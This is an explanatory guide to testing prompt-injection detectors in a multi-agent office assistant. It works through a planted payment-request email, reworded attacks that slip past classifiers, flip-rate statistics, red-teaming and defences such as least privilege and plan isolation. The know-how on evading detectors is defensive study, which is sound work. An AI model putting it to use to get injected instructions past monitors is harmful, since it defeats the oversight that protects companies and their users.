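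A small first part makes the threshold unreliable. With 400 texts, a 1% threshold lies at the fourth-highest score, and the true false-alarm rate at that threshold could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.2%. With 1,500 texts, the range is 0.6% to 1.6%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* had only 41 benign texts in its validation data. That was enough to choose thresholds by F1 averaged over both classes, as the paper did, but too few to set a 1% limit, because one false alarm among 41 texts is a rate of 2.4%.

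The source of the texts used to set a threshold can matter more than their number. *Beyond AUROC* set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on 200 curated instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. For one detector, MTK, the false-alarm rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of method and language model exceeded 5%. With only 200 texts, chance could explain rates up to about 9%, but MTK had fewer false alarms when its thresholds were set on equally small samples of real prompts, so the curated text was the main problem. Most of these methods detect jailbreaks from a language model's internal signals, so the figures don't carry over to fine-tuned text classifiers, but the risk does because any threshold depends on the texts used to set it.

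The company also has to choose between one threshold for everything and a separate one for each kind of text. A single threshold is simpler, but if orders between agents score higher than bank records, it will either flag too many orders or be needlessly lenient with bank records. Separate thresholds avoid this but require about 3,000 harmless texts of each kind, half to set the threshold and half to check it.

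From here on the threshold stays fixed, as in Biswas's tests, because an operator can't reset it for each new attack. Calculating what a slightly different threshold would have caught is still useful. In *Beyond AUROC*, MTK on Llama 2 caught 11.4% of one family of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. A company that knew this might accept the extra false alarms.

### 3. Check the training data for overlap with the test

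If the detector's training data are public, the tester can search them for the test texts. Liu searched for the first 80 characters of each attack and the first 120 characters of each harmless document, ignoring case and spacing. The search should include harmless texts because a detector may raise fewer false alarms on emails it was trained on than on new ones. PIGuard's training data, for example, contained 31% of BIPIA's clean emails.

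A search for exact copies misses lightly edited ones. For some of their tests, Shire and Kim therefore also removed texts whose short character sequences were too similar to those of a training text. This check still misses fully reworded copies, so the tester should also ask who wrote the attacks and whether the same template or generator produced both the training and test sets.

Most developers don't publish their training data, so a tester usually can't check whether it included a given attack. The tester can instead use attacks that first appeared after the detector's release. The detector can't have been trained on these, although its data may have included older attacks of the same type. It also helps to keep one test set private and use it rarely, because each time a developer changes the detector in response to the results, the test set influences the detector much as training data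 would.

### 4. Hold out whole sources and whole attack families

A developer who trains a detector can leave one dataset out of training at a time and test the detector on it. A company that buys a finished detector can't retrain it, but can test it on sources that the search in step 3 didn't find in the training data.

Developers should also test the detector on attack families left out of its training data. A family is a set of attacks with the same goal or technique, such as hijacking an answer or requesting a payment, while a source is a collection made by one group of people. One family may appear in several sources, so leaving out a source can still leave similar attacks in the training data. Leaving out a family removes them, but the detector may still recognise the habits of the people who collected the test attacks. Each test removes a different kind of overlap between training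 and test data, so a developer with the resources should run both.

The results should list every attack family separately, because an average can hide large differences. In *Beyond AUROC*, with a threshold set on real users' prompts, MTK caught an average of 57.0% of attacks on Llama 2 across the twelve families, but the rate for individual families ranged from 3.4% to 96.3%. Rates for small families are rough estimates. If a detector catches half of the attacks in a family, the 95% margin of error is about ±14 percentage points with 50 attacks and ±10 with 100.

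Developers should also train the detector more than once, because a single training run can be a very poor guide to how well it handles unfamiliar attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* reports results for DeBERTa trained on three different samples of the same pool of about 1,000 texts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the three detectors caught an average of 94.5% of attacks from familiar sources. On a new set of injections mixed with hard benign texts, they caught an average of 60.0%, with a standard deviation of 36.9 points.

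### 5. Test rewordings in matched pairs

A matched pair is an attack and a rewording of it that makes the same request. Because only the wording differs, any difference in the classifier's verdicts must come from the wording. The attacks can come from published benchmarks, and people or a language model can write the rewordings as ordinary paraphrases.

The writers should finish all the paraphrases before the detector scores any. If they could revise a text after seeing its score, the miss rate would depend on how long they kept trying. The red-teaming in step 7 covers attackers who keep trying.

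**Does the rewording keep the request?** The tester first lists the original request's action, recipient, amount and any conditions. Two people who don't know the detector's verdicts then make the same list from the rewording alone. If their lists don't match the original, the tester discards the rewording. A program can check exact values, such as an account number. Fetterman did similar checks on scripts and rejected any rewrite that didn't keep the original's web addresses, file paths and arguments.

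A language model can help with the checking but shouldn't do it alone. The judge that Pinneri and Louizos used was reliable only at a very strict setting, where it accepted 6.5% of the pairs it should have. A filter that strict may keep mainly the rewordings closest to the original, which would make the test too easy.

To check whether a reworded attack still works, the tester needs a copy of the agent with no detector, no network connection and no real data. Its tools should be imitations that record each call without carrying it out. The agent processes the document three times, once with the original attack, once with the reworded one and once with no attack.

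The test includes a clean document because an agent may do what the attack requests even without the attack. Biswas measured how often the models did this and subtracted that rate from the attack's success rate. Where success left an obvious trace, such as a summary in the wrong language, Biswas checked for it with a program. For the rest, Biswas asked another language model a strict yes-or-no question. The payments agent is easy to check because the mock payment tool records any payment to the stranger's account.

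An agent can act differently each time it reads the same document, so the tester should run each version several times. Suppose the agent makes the payment in 8 of 10 runs with the original, 7 of 10 with the rewording and none with the clean document. The rewording clearly works. If a rewording works in none of the 10 runs, the tester should set it aside but not delete it, because another agent might follow it. The report should then give two miss rates, one for all rewordings that keep the request and one for only those that also worked. The first measures the detector's performance, and the second is closer to the company's risk.

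In a multi-agent system, the agents themselves reword some attacks. The tester can plant a benchmark attack in an email, let an isolated copy of the mail agent summarise it, and check whether the attack's request is still in the summary. If it is, the email and the summary are a matched pair. By repeating this with many attacks, the company can measure how many requests survive a summary and how many of those the detector misses.

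Pairs can also test the effect of surrounding text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) gave guard models the same harmful query with and without the kind of documents a search system adds to a prompt, and counted how often the verdict changed. For guards that check a chatbot's answers, it labelled 150 of the changed verdicts by hand, 30 for each guard. Testers should also read a sample of changed verdicts, because some apparent misses will be correct verdicts on texts that are no longer attacks.

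### The flip rate and its margin of error

The flip rate is the share of caught originals with at least one missed rewording. If *C* is the set of originals that the detector caught, then

flip rate = (number of originals in *C* with at least one missed rewording) / |*C*|.

This is Pinneri and Louizos's measure for guard models, limited to changes from caught to missed.

Suppose a detector has caught 200 attacks, and the tester has five rewordings of each, 1,000 in all. The detector misses 120 of the rewordings, which come from 48 of the original attacks. The miss rate is 120/1,000, or 12%, and the flip rate is 48/200, or 24%. An attacker who tried all five rewordings of a randomly chosen attack would therefore get past the detector about a quarter of the time.

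To calculate a margin of error, the tester needs to know how strongly the misses cluster. If they were independent, about 47% of the originals (1 − 0.88⁵) would have had a missed rewording, or 94 of them. Only 48 did, so some attacks must be much easier to reword past the detector than others. Suppose that 8 originals had one missed rewording, 17 had two, 15 had three, 7 had four and 1 had all five. Each original has ten possible pairs of rewordings, which makes 2,000 pairs, and in 114 of them the detector missed both. The correlation within a family is then

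*ρ* = (*q* − *m*²) / (*m*(1 − *m*)) = (0.057 − 0.0144) / 0.1056 ≈ 0.4,

where *q* is the share of pairs with two misses (114/2,000) and *m* is the miss rate. With *k* rewordings per original and *n* rewordings in total, the 95% margin is

1.96 · √(*m*(1 − *m*)(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*).

If the 1,000 rewordings are treated as independent (*ρ* = 0), the margin of error is ±2.0 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.4, it is about ±3.2, the same as for 385 independent texts. Adding originals would narrow the margin more than adding rewordings. At the same correlation, 1,000 rewordings made from 500 originals, two each, would give ±2.4. The flip rate has a margin of ±5.9 because it is calculated from only 200 originals.

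Flip rates are comparable only when the tests used the same number of rewordings. In the example, choosing two of the five rewordings at random would give a flip rate of about 18%, and choosing one would give 12%. The style of the rewordings also matters. One of the guards that Pinneri and Louizos tested wrongly changed its verdict on 0.06% of the answers it had confidently called safe when given ordinary paraphrases, and on 18.9% when given paraphrases in unusual styles such as legalese. Some of the unusual paraphrases also strayed from the original meaning, so not all of the increase is due to style.

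The flip rate also exaggerates the harm done by rewording, because it starts only from attacks that the detector caught. Some of those would have been near the threshold, where almost any edit could turn a catch into a miss. The flip rate also leaves out edits that turn misses into catches. Suppose the tester had begun with 250 attacks, of which the detector missed 50, and that the detector caught 60 of the 250 rewordings of those missed attacks. It would have caught 80% of the originals and 75.2% of the rewordings (940 of 1,250), so rewording would have lowered detection by 4.8 points, not the 12 given by the flip rate. The tester should reword the missed attacks as well and report both comparisons.

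### 6. Test hard benign texts

The best hard benign texts come from the company's own files. In the office, these might be a security newsletter, instructions from the IT department and the planning agent's legitimate payment orders. If there are too few, people can write more. The 600 texts written for Shire and Kim's test cover eight categories, including security lessons, analyses of attacks, company policy and harmless role-play. Their word-frequency classifier gave an attack score of 0.85 even to a user's request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking.

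Benign texts that are hard for a detector to classify are also hard for people to label. If an attack is mislabelled as benign and the detector catches it, the catch counts as a false alarm. Labellers should therefore work separately and without knowing the detector's verdicts.

Defenders should report results for real and purpose-written texts separately. Adding more hard benign texts to the training data for Shire and Kim's DeBERTa cut its false alarm rate on purpose-written test texts from 48.1% to 0.1%, but barely helped on texts from public sources. A developer who had tested only on purpose-written texts would have believed the problem was solved.

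The tester should also record which texts are phrased as instructions. Among the texts from public sources, DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of those that contained an explicit instruction, such as a request to play a role, and 24.7% of the others. So a company with several agents needs plenty of legitimate instructions in its test.

### Ranking what to red-team with the indicator-token test

Human red-teaming is expensive, so it helps to know where to start. Fetterman proposes a test that needs no rewritten attacks. It removes telltale tokens from ordinary malicious examples and compares how a fine-tuned model and its base model react.

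The tester groups the examples by telltale command. In each example, the tester replaces the embedding of each of the command's tokens (the numbers that represent the token at the model's input) with the average embedding across the model's vocabulary. This keeps the command's position but removes the information about which word was there. The tester then measures how much the model's confidence in a malicious verdict changes, averages the change within each group, and repeats the test on the base model.

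Removing the command usually lowers a model's confidence that a script is malicious, because the command was evidence of malice. If the base model's confidence falls but the fine-tuned model's rises, fine-tuning has reversed the command's role, which is a warning sign. Fetterman found this clearly in one of seven groups of PowerShell scripts, those with a command that fetches web content. On a log-odds scale, removing the command lowered the base model's confidence by 1.60 and raised the fine-tuned model's by 1.13. Groups with such a reversal are the first to red-team. In the web-content group, the fine-tuned model missed all four rewrites that called the command by another name.

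It isn't obvious why the test should work, because if removing a command makes the model more suspicious, a rewrite that avoids the command should be easier to catch. Fetterman argues that the security model had come to judge these scripts by their web addresses and other contents, and that the rewrite also disrupted how it used this evidence. That may be right, but one flagged group is little evidence. Of the security model's 19 misses, 15 came from rewrites outside the flagged pattern, so a defender can use the test to decide where to begin but not to declare a group safe.

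For prompt injection, the groups might be stock phrases for overriding instructions, claims of authority and expressions of urgency. A pretrained encoder can't classify text without a trained output layer, so a developer could train only that layer, leave the encoder unchanged, and use the result as the base model. The test also requires access to the internals of both models. A customer who can see only scores can delete the words from the text and compare two versions of a detector, but this is cruder because deletion also changes the sentence.

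### 7. Commission authorised red-teaming

The first six steps use attacks that nobody has revised in response to the detector. In red-teaming, people try to get past the defences and learn from failed attempts. They need written permission that states which systems they may attack, when they must stop and who may keep the attack texts. They should work on an isolated copy of the whole assistant with dummy accounts, since a successful attack on the live system could move real money.

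The company must decide how much the red team can see. If the red team learns only whether the payment went through, it has the same information as an outside attacker. If it also sees the detector's scores, it will find weaknesses faster. Sharing the scores is the right choice when attackers can download the detector and test it privately. A company that can pay for only one exercise will usually learn more by sharing them, but it shouldn't present the result as an outside attacker's likely success rate.

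The red team also has to set the number of attempts in advance, because a reported breach means little if readers don't know whether it took 5 attempts or 5,000. A useful report gives the share of scenarios breached after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and the number of alerts the team set off. It describes each weakness by class, such as requests phrased as routine corrections, and the text of the successful attacks stays in a restricted file. After a repair, the team needs new attacks, because the old ones have become a fixed test set.

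Language models can do some of this work continuously. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal* presents a talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju on a prompt classifier that automated agents keep attacking while it is in service. The verified misses go into its training data, along with legitimate prompts it wrongly blocked. One drawback covered in the talk is that machines produce so many findings that sorting out the false ones becomes a separate job. The checks from step 5 can help, since a finding counts as a miss only if the text still conveys the request and an isolated agent acts on it.

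### 8. Monitor after release and retest after changes

Once the detector is in service, the company can count its alerts but not its misses. Reading a random sample of unflagged messages won't help much. If 1 message in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches 90% of them, about 1 unflagged message in 100,000 is an attack, so someone who reads 1,000 of them has about a 1% chance of finding one. The company can find misses more efficiently by working backwards from harm, for example by tracing every disputed payment to the messages that led to it. It can also send known attacks through an isolated copy of the system on a schedule, which at least confirms that the detector is still running with the intended settings.

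Alert counts give earlier warning of a change. The office expects about 20 false alarms a day, and if they are independent, the number should rarely go above 30. A jump to 40 would mean something had changed, perhaps because of an attack campaign or a new invoice template. The company should therefore count alerts separately for each tool and each pair of agents. A sudden drop also needs investigation, because text may have stopped reaching the detector.

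Some changes call for a retest even if the number of alerts stays the same:

- a new agent, or a new route between existing agents;
- a new tool, or a tool with new fields or a new output format;
- a new language model behind an agent, because it will word its summaries differently;
- a new version of the detector, or a change in how the system splits long texts.

Format deserves particular attention. Shire and Kim put hard benign texts into JSON, surrounded them with other text, or added an official-looking opening. DeBERTa flagged 81.1% of the results, compared with 38.3% of their full set of hard benign texts in plain form. The company can't detect a format change by rerunning old recordings, because those still have the old format, so it has to return to step 1 and record new ones.

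The talk presented by SecWest recommends releasing a new version of the detector only if the detection rate holds and false alarms stay within the agreed limit. This rule should apply to each attack family, not just to the average. *Beyond AUROC* shows why with MTK, which scores a prompt by comparing it with 1,600 reference prompts. On Llama 3, replacing 200 of these with examples of one poorly detected family raised detection of that family from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average detection of the other eleven from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same kind of change lowered detection of the target family from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

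### Reading the results

The table shows invented results for the office assistant's detector, with the threshold set to give a 1% false-alarm rate on tool outputs. The margins of error are based on treating the texts as independent, except the margin for the miss rate on rewordings, which is based on the correlation of 0.4.

| Test | Size | Result | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, familiar sources | 1,000 attacks | 97% caught | ±1.1 |
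| Attacks from a new source | 400 attacks | 71% caught | ±4.4 |
| Attacks from a new family | 300 attacks | 58% caught | ±5.6 |
| Rewordings of caught attacks | 1,000 rewordings | 12% missed | ±3.2 |
| Flip rate | 200 originals | 24% | ±5.9 |
| Ordinary tool outputs | 1,500 texts | 1.2% flagged | ±0.6 |
| Harmless messages between agents | 1,500 texts | 4.0% flagged | ±1.0 |
| Hard benign texts | 600 texts | 22% flagged | ±3.3 |
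| Harmless tasks | 300 tasks | 19% blocked | ±4.4 |
| Tool outputs after a format change | 1,500 texts | 9.0% flagged | ±1.4 |
| Red team, detector on | 20 scenarios | 9 breached | ±22 |
| Red team, detector off | 20 scenarios | 14 breached | ±20 |

The detector's fall from 97% on familiar sources to 71% on a new one suggests that it relies partly on features of its training sources. The tester can put familiar attacks into the new source's format and new attacks into a familiar format. If detection drops for familiar attacks in the new format, the format is the problem. If detection stays low for new attacks in the familiar format, the problem is the attacks' wording or goal.

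If a detector misses most attacks of one family, the tester should first check whether the developer counts that family as an attack. False notices of new bank details, for instance, may fall outside the developer's definition. In that case the company needs another defence against them, even if the detector's score on its own task improves.

When the detector misses rewordings in clusters, the 48 originals with a missed rewording are worth reading closely. If the missed rewordings all lack the same phrase, the detector probably depended on that phrase. The scores of the missed rewordings are also worth checking, because slightly lowering the threshold will catch those just below it but not those near zero.

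**The detector raises few false alarms on tool outputs but more on messages.** It may be reacting to instructions in general, even harmless ones. To check, the tester can compare the false-alarm rate on messages that delegate work with the rate on messages that only report a result. The 4.0% false-alarm rate on messages helps explain why 19% of harmless tasks are blocked when only 1.2% of tool outputs are flagged, since one flagged message is enough to stop a task.

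**If the classifier raises many false alarms only on hard benign texts**, its overall false-alarm rate depends on how common those texts are. If they make up 5% of the tool outputs and the rest are flagged as often as the ordinary ones, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1.2% + 0.05 × 22%, or about 2.2%. For a security company, where they might be half of all text, it would be almost 12%.

The rate rose from 1.2% to 9.0% after the format change. The detector and its threshold stayed the same, so the increase must come from the texts. Converting the new records back to the old format will show whether the format or the content caused it. The company should also repeat the attack tests, because the change may have lowered detection too.

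The detector scored 97% on familiar attacks, yet the red team breached 9 of 20 scenarios. These results are consistent because the red team could revise its attacks. The team breached 14 scenarios with the detector off, but the difference could easily be chance in a test this small, so the company can't yet tell how much the detector helped. If the team had also breached 9 with the detector off, the agents or their permissions, rather than the detector, would have protected the other 11.

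## What narrows the gap, and what limits the harm of a missed attack?

A company that finds gaps in its detector can train it on better data, combine it with other signals or replace it with a larger model. It can also restrict its agents so that a missed attack does less damage. Most of the evidence for better detectors comes from fixed attacks. The restrictions have had fewer tests, but some don't depend on recognising an attack.

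### More hard benign texts in the training data

The obvious remedy for false alarms on hard benign texts is to train on more such texts. Shire and Kim added 419 purpose-written examples to their training data and retrained DeBERTa and DistilBERT five times each. All the attacks in their tests were static.

| Measure | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
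| False alarms, purpose-written hard benign texts | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| False alarms, hard benign texts from public sources | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| F1, held-out test | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| F1, specialist subjects | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

Nearly all the improvement came on test texts that resembled the new training texts. DistilBERT's false-alarm rate fell 7 points on texts from public sources, but that drop isn't statistically significant across the five runs. When Shire and Kim varied the number of added texts between 100 and 419, the false-alarm rate on public-source texts showed no trend. Pooling the two kinds of text would have hidden this. DeBERTa's pooled false-alarm rate fell from 38.3% to 18.4%, and a developer who saw only that result might have expected another few hundred examples to remove the remaining false alarms.

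They didn't try adding hard benign texts that matched the public sources. An operator can do the equivalent by collecting harmless messages from its own system, and this will probably help with messages of the same kind. Changing the training method is a weaker option, because the best of the seven general remedies Fomin tried closed less than a tenth of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

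### Training for one class of attack

Fine-tuning a detector on examples of an attack can work well when the developer knows which attack to expect. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on planted instructions that take effect only when a condition is met later in the conversation. Against an agent built on Llama 3.3, these attacks succeeded 34.3% of the time without a defence, 31.7% with the released version of PIGuard and 22.7% with the released version of Prompt Guard 2. After the detectors were fine-tuned on examples of such attacks, the success rates fell to 8.1% with PIGuard and 7.5% with Prompt Guard 2, with thresholds set for about 1% false alarms.

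Szczepaniak and colleagues also built their own detector, DeFuse, which is much simpler than a transformer. It divides a text into overlapping windows of 15 words, turns each window into a list of numbers, and scores it with a linear classifier. The text's score is its highest window score, so harmless writing around an instruction can't dilute the score, as happened with the detectors Biswas tested. DeFuse takes 1.16 milliseconds per document on a laptop, compared with 30.84 for Prompt Guard 2.

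The benign half of DeFuse's training data came only from the Enron emails, so Szczepaniak and colleagues tested it on four other collections. They set the threshold to give 5% false alarms on Enron and kept it fixed. On 100-word extracts, DeFuse caught every attack in all four collections, with false-alarm rates between 5.5% and 8.5%. On complete documents, it still caught at least 99.9% of attacks, but it flagged 46.0% of harmless Wikipedia articles and 83.9% of harmless government reports.

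Long documents cause this because each window is another chance of a false alarm, as each message is in a task. If the windows are independent, a threshold that gives 5% on an email with 38 windows would give

1 − 0.95^(1335/38) ≈ 83.5%

on a government report with 1,335, almost exactly what the test found. The operator can correct for this by making the threshold stricter for longer texts. To keep the rate for a whole document at *α*, each of its *N* windows needs a rate of 1 − (1 − *α*)^(1/*N*).

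Length alone probably doesn't explain the rise, though Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute it to length and not to the documents' subject. The median page in C4, a collection of web text, has 40 windows, about the same as an Enron email, yet DeFuse flagged 17.7% of the harmless pages and 5.8% of the harmless emails. A few very long pages might account for some of that difference, but the false-alarm rate was also higher on C4 when every text had 100 words.

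DeFuse was trained on attacks generated from 70% of the sentence patterns, conditions and requests, then tested on unseen attacks generated from the remaining 30% of each. Across ten such splits, it caught an average of 88.0% of the attacks with 4.7% false alarms. This is a good result for new wordings, but the same generator produced the training and test attacks and the attackers' goals overlapped, so the test is easier than one with a new family of attacks.

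DeFuse's best result, cutting successful attacks to 3.0%, also requires a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate per tool output. If the alarms were independent, about 16% of harmless tasks with 3.5 outputs would trigger one. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, 25.8% of the attacks succeeded. The retrained Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard may therefore be the better choice where false alarms cause serious problems. All these results come from fixed attacks, and Szczepaniak and colleagues warn that they haven't tested DeFuse against an attacker who rewords the condition to evade it.

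Training on the right kind of input doesn't always work either, as Sheltron's low detection rate on AgentDojo showed.

### Hand-written signals

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* takes another approach, using rules to give the detector explicit evidence about the structure of an attack. A text gains points if it contains instructions meant to replace earlier ones, imitates a system message or gives the model a new role. Some combinations of these features add extra points, and a text loses points if it appears only to discuss such attacks. A small classifier then combines the rule-based score with the score from a fine-tuned RoBERTa, an encoder similar to DeBERTa.

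The table shows detection rates at 1% false alarms, averaged over three training samples. The rules contribute either one total or a separate number for each kind of evidence.

| Test | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with rule total | RoBERTa with separate rule scores | DeBERTa, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | 55.1% | 56.3% | 56.3% | 74.4% |
| Harmful requests from a new source | 43.6% | 45.6% | 45.6% | 33.7% |
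| Injections mixed with hard benign texts | 11.1% | 10.1% | 27.9% | 35.2% |
| Injections from a new source | 10.0% | 9.9% | 11.8% | 9.8% |

Most of the gains are one or two percentage points. The one large gain, from 11.1% to 27.9%, is uncertain because RoBERTa's own result varied a lot between training samples, and DeBERTa did better without any rules. Similar signals can also make detection worse. On the same test, a word-frequency classifier caught 23.2% of attacks, but only 1.2% after the researchers added the rules and a set of flags for suspicious phrases. Adding the flags alone had almost the same effect, presumably because the hard benign texts contain those phrases too.

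No detector came first on every test, and the tests used a fixed set of attacks. The rules may be more useful for explaining alerts than for catching attacks, since the system records which rules a text matched and an operator can check them.

### General language models as guards

A general language model can draw on much more knowledge than a small encoder. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prompt such a model to check whether a tool output contains an injection and, if so, to copy it out. Ordinary code then finds and deletes that text in the output, so the agent can continue with the rest. They tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

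| Guard | False alarms | Attacks missed | Successful attacks | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 28.4% | 22.0% | 18.9% | 29.7% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 72.0% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 76.4% |

With a capable model, PromptArmor made the agent more useful under attack than it was with no defence. Small models did much worse. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters flagged 62.6% of clean outputs when it answered directly, and missed 75.7% of attacks when it reasoned first. The 8-billion-parameter version missed 26.6% without reasoning and 15.8% with it, which fits Liu's mixed results with judges of about that size. Only the 32-billion-parameter version came close to GPT-4.1, but it has about 370 times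 as many parameters as the backbone of the larger Prompt Guard 2 and has to run on every tool output.

The figures in the table come from fixed attacks, but Shi and colleagues also ran an adaptive test. The program AgentVigil revised its attack templates using feedback from agents protected by PromptArmor, and the best five succeeded 0.34% of the time. But those templates weren't very strong. They succeeded 37.0% of the time against an agent with no defence, compared with 70.5% for templates that AgentVigil had developed against undefended agents.

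A better attacker might succeed much more often. Ma and colleagues tested their own attack program and four earlier ones, including AgentVigil, on DataFilter, another defence that removes injected text. Their program succeeded 33.4% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the best of the earlier four. A low success rate for AgentVigil is therefore weak evidence that a defence of this kind is robust.

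A guard that is itself a language model may also follow instructions in the text it is judging, as Biswas's test with one added sentence showed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards that screen for harmful content and found that two could be made to produce it instead of blocking it. The most accurate guard, a version of Qwen3Guard, was right on 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of new ones, so size and general knowledge hadn't removed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

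In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) tried to improve a guard's judgement by splitting the work among three copies of a model. One argues that the text is an injection, another argues that it is harmless, and the third decides. They compared this setup with a single judge on 5,000 attack emails from a public competition and 330 harmless prompts containing attack-like words.

| Model | Attacks caught, single judge | Attacks caught, court | False alarms, single judge | False alarms, court |
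|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4 mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

With two of the three models, the court raised fewer false alarms but caught far fewer attacks. Raising an ordinary detector's threshold has the same effect, so the debate may have made the guard more lenient without making it better at telling attacks from harmless text. Only a comparison at equal false-alarm rates could show whether it did. The court also needs three model calls per text. Wu and Maslowski report that a local language model can take several seconds to classify a text, while Qualifire's small fine-tuned Sentinel takes about 0.02 seconds. They tested only fixed attacks.

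### Least privilege

If the stranger's email gets past the company's detector, what happens next depends on what the agents are allowed to do. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the principle of least privilege, under which an agent should have only the permissions its current task requires and lose them when the task ends.

In the office assistant, the mail agent needs to read messages but not to send money. The payments agent needs to pay suppliers, but only those the company already knows. The company can therefore put a few lines of ordinary code between the payments agent and the bank:

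allow a payment only if the account is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit.

The detector misses the planted request, the mail agent includes it in a summary, and the planning agent orders a payment of €1,200. The payments agent writes the tool call. The code that handles the call never reads the email, so the email's wording can't affect the check. It looks up the account, doesn't find it on the list, and blocks the payment.

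Rules also reduce what an attacker gains from trying again. With a miss rate of 5% and agents that follow 40% of the attacks, 100 independent tries gave an 87% chance of at least one success. Rules multiply the chance of success on each try by *r*, the chance that they permit the resulting action. For a payment to an unapproved account, *r* is zero, so no number of tries will succeed. This assumes that the code has no errors and that the agents can't edit the list of approved accounts. If the planning agent can add suppliers, the attacker only has to get the new account added first.

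Tests of such rules are encouraging. *NOMOS* (2026) describes Progent, a system that checks the name and arguments of every tool call against explicit rules. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacker succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 28.0% against PIGuard and 52.4% with no defence. In a small preliminary test in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), attacks on one defence that acts outside the model succeeded 4.2% of the time before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards.

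Progent's remaining 7.7% may come from attacks that need only actions the rules permit. Another possible weakness is that a language model writes Progent's rules for each task and updates them during the task. NOMOS instead derives its rules from a written policy, checks them for defects before use and calls no model while the agent works. But someone has to write that policy and keep it up to date.

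The approved list makes the assistant less useful too. It can't pay a new caterer until an employee adds the account, and an urgent deposit may have to wait until Monday. The list also doesn't stop harmful payments to approved accounts. For example, an attacker could get the assistant to pay the caterer twice. Requiring each payment to match an unpaid invoice would prevent that, but it would also block legitimate advance payments unless the company wrote an exception.

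### Human approval

A person can decide the cases that are too varied for fixed rules, such as the first payment to a new supplier, but there is a danger of asking too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about file-handling agents, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the action would do (some reports had both problems). Some of the users had faced hundreds of requests in one session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that a long run of approvals may reflect habit or fatigue, so the system shouldn't treat it as growing trust.

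*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to ask people for approval less often. The system blocks whatever a deny rule forbids, then approves low-risk actions automatically and sends only the rest to a person. An action's risk depends on how much damage it could do and whether anyone can undo it. The office could forbid agents to edit the approved list, allow small payments that match an invoice, and ask the bookkeeper about other payments. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes other systems that ask a person to approve a whole plan once, or interrupt only when an action would reach outside an isolated environment.

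Reviewers who approve actions one at a time can still miss an attack spread over several steps. A request on Monday to register a supplier and a request on Friday to pay it may each look routine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a review screen that shows what the latest action would complete when combined with earlier ones. Reviewers who used it decided faster than those who read a log with the same evidence. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, but the test was too small to be sure of that difference.

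The approval screen should also take its facts from the tool call and the original documents. If the bookkeeper sees only the planning agent's explanation that a supplier has changed banks, the attacker has in effect written the request for approval. A screen that shows the new account number next to the one on last month's invoice lets the bookkeeper compare the two.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

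Permissions limit single actions, but a more thorough design prevents outside text from choosing the actions at all. The best-known example is CaMeL, proposed by Debenedetti and colleagues in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) explains, CaMeL uses a privileged language model that receives only trusted instructions and a quarantined one that handles untrusted data. A special interpreter carries out the steps and enforces rules on what may happen to each piece of data.

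If the office assistant worked this way and an employee asked it to pay this week's catering invoice, the privileged model would write the plan before any agent opened the inbox. The plan would be to find the invoice, extract the amount, look up the caterer's account in the approved list, and pay. The quarantined model would read the email and return the amount. The stranger's line might make that model return a wrong amount, but it couldn't cause a second payment, because the quarantined model can't add steps to the plan. The interpreter could also require approval for any amount that came from an email and exceeded the usual price.

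*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the plan is fixed from the user's request and a monitor allows only the planned calls. One drawback of the arrangement, as described, is that someone must write a policy for each task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that isolating outside content also makes it harder for an agent to combine information from several sources, and that the system becomes more complicated.

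The design suits requests whose steps are known in advance. If an employee tells the assistant to deal with whatever is in the inbox, the steps depend on the emails, and a plan written without reading them can't specify much. The company then has to forbid such requests, ask a person to approve each new step, or let outside text influence the plan. The attacks that Ma and colleagues ran against PIGuard succeeded most often on these open-ended requests, so the requests that most need the separation are also the ones where it is hardest to maintain.

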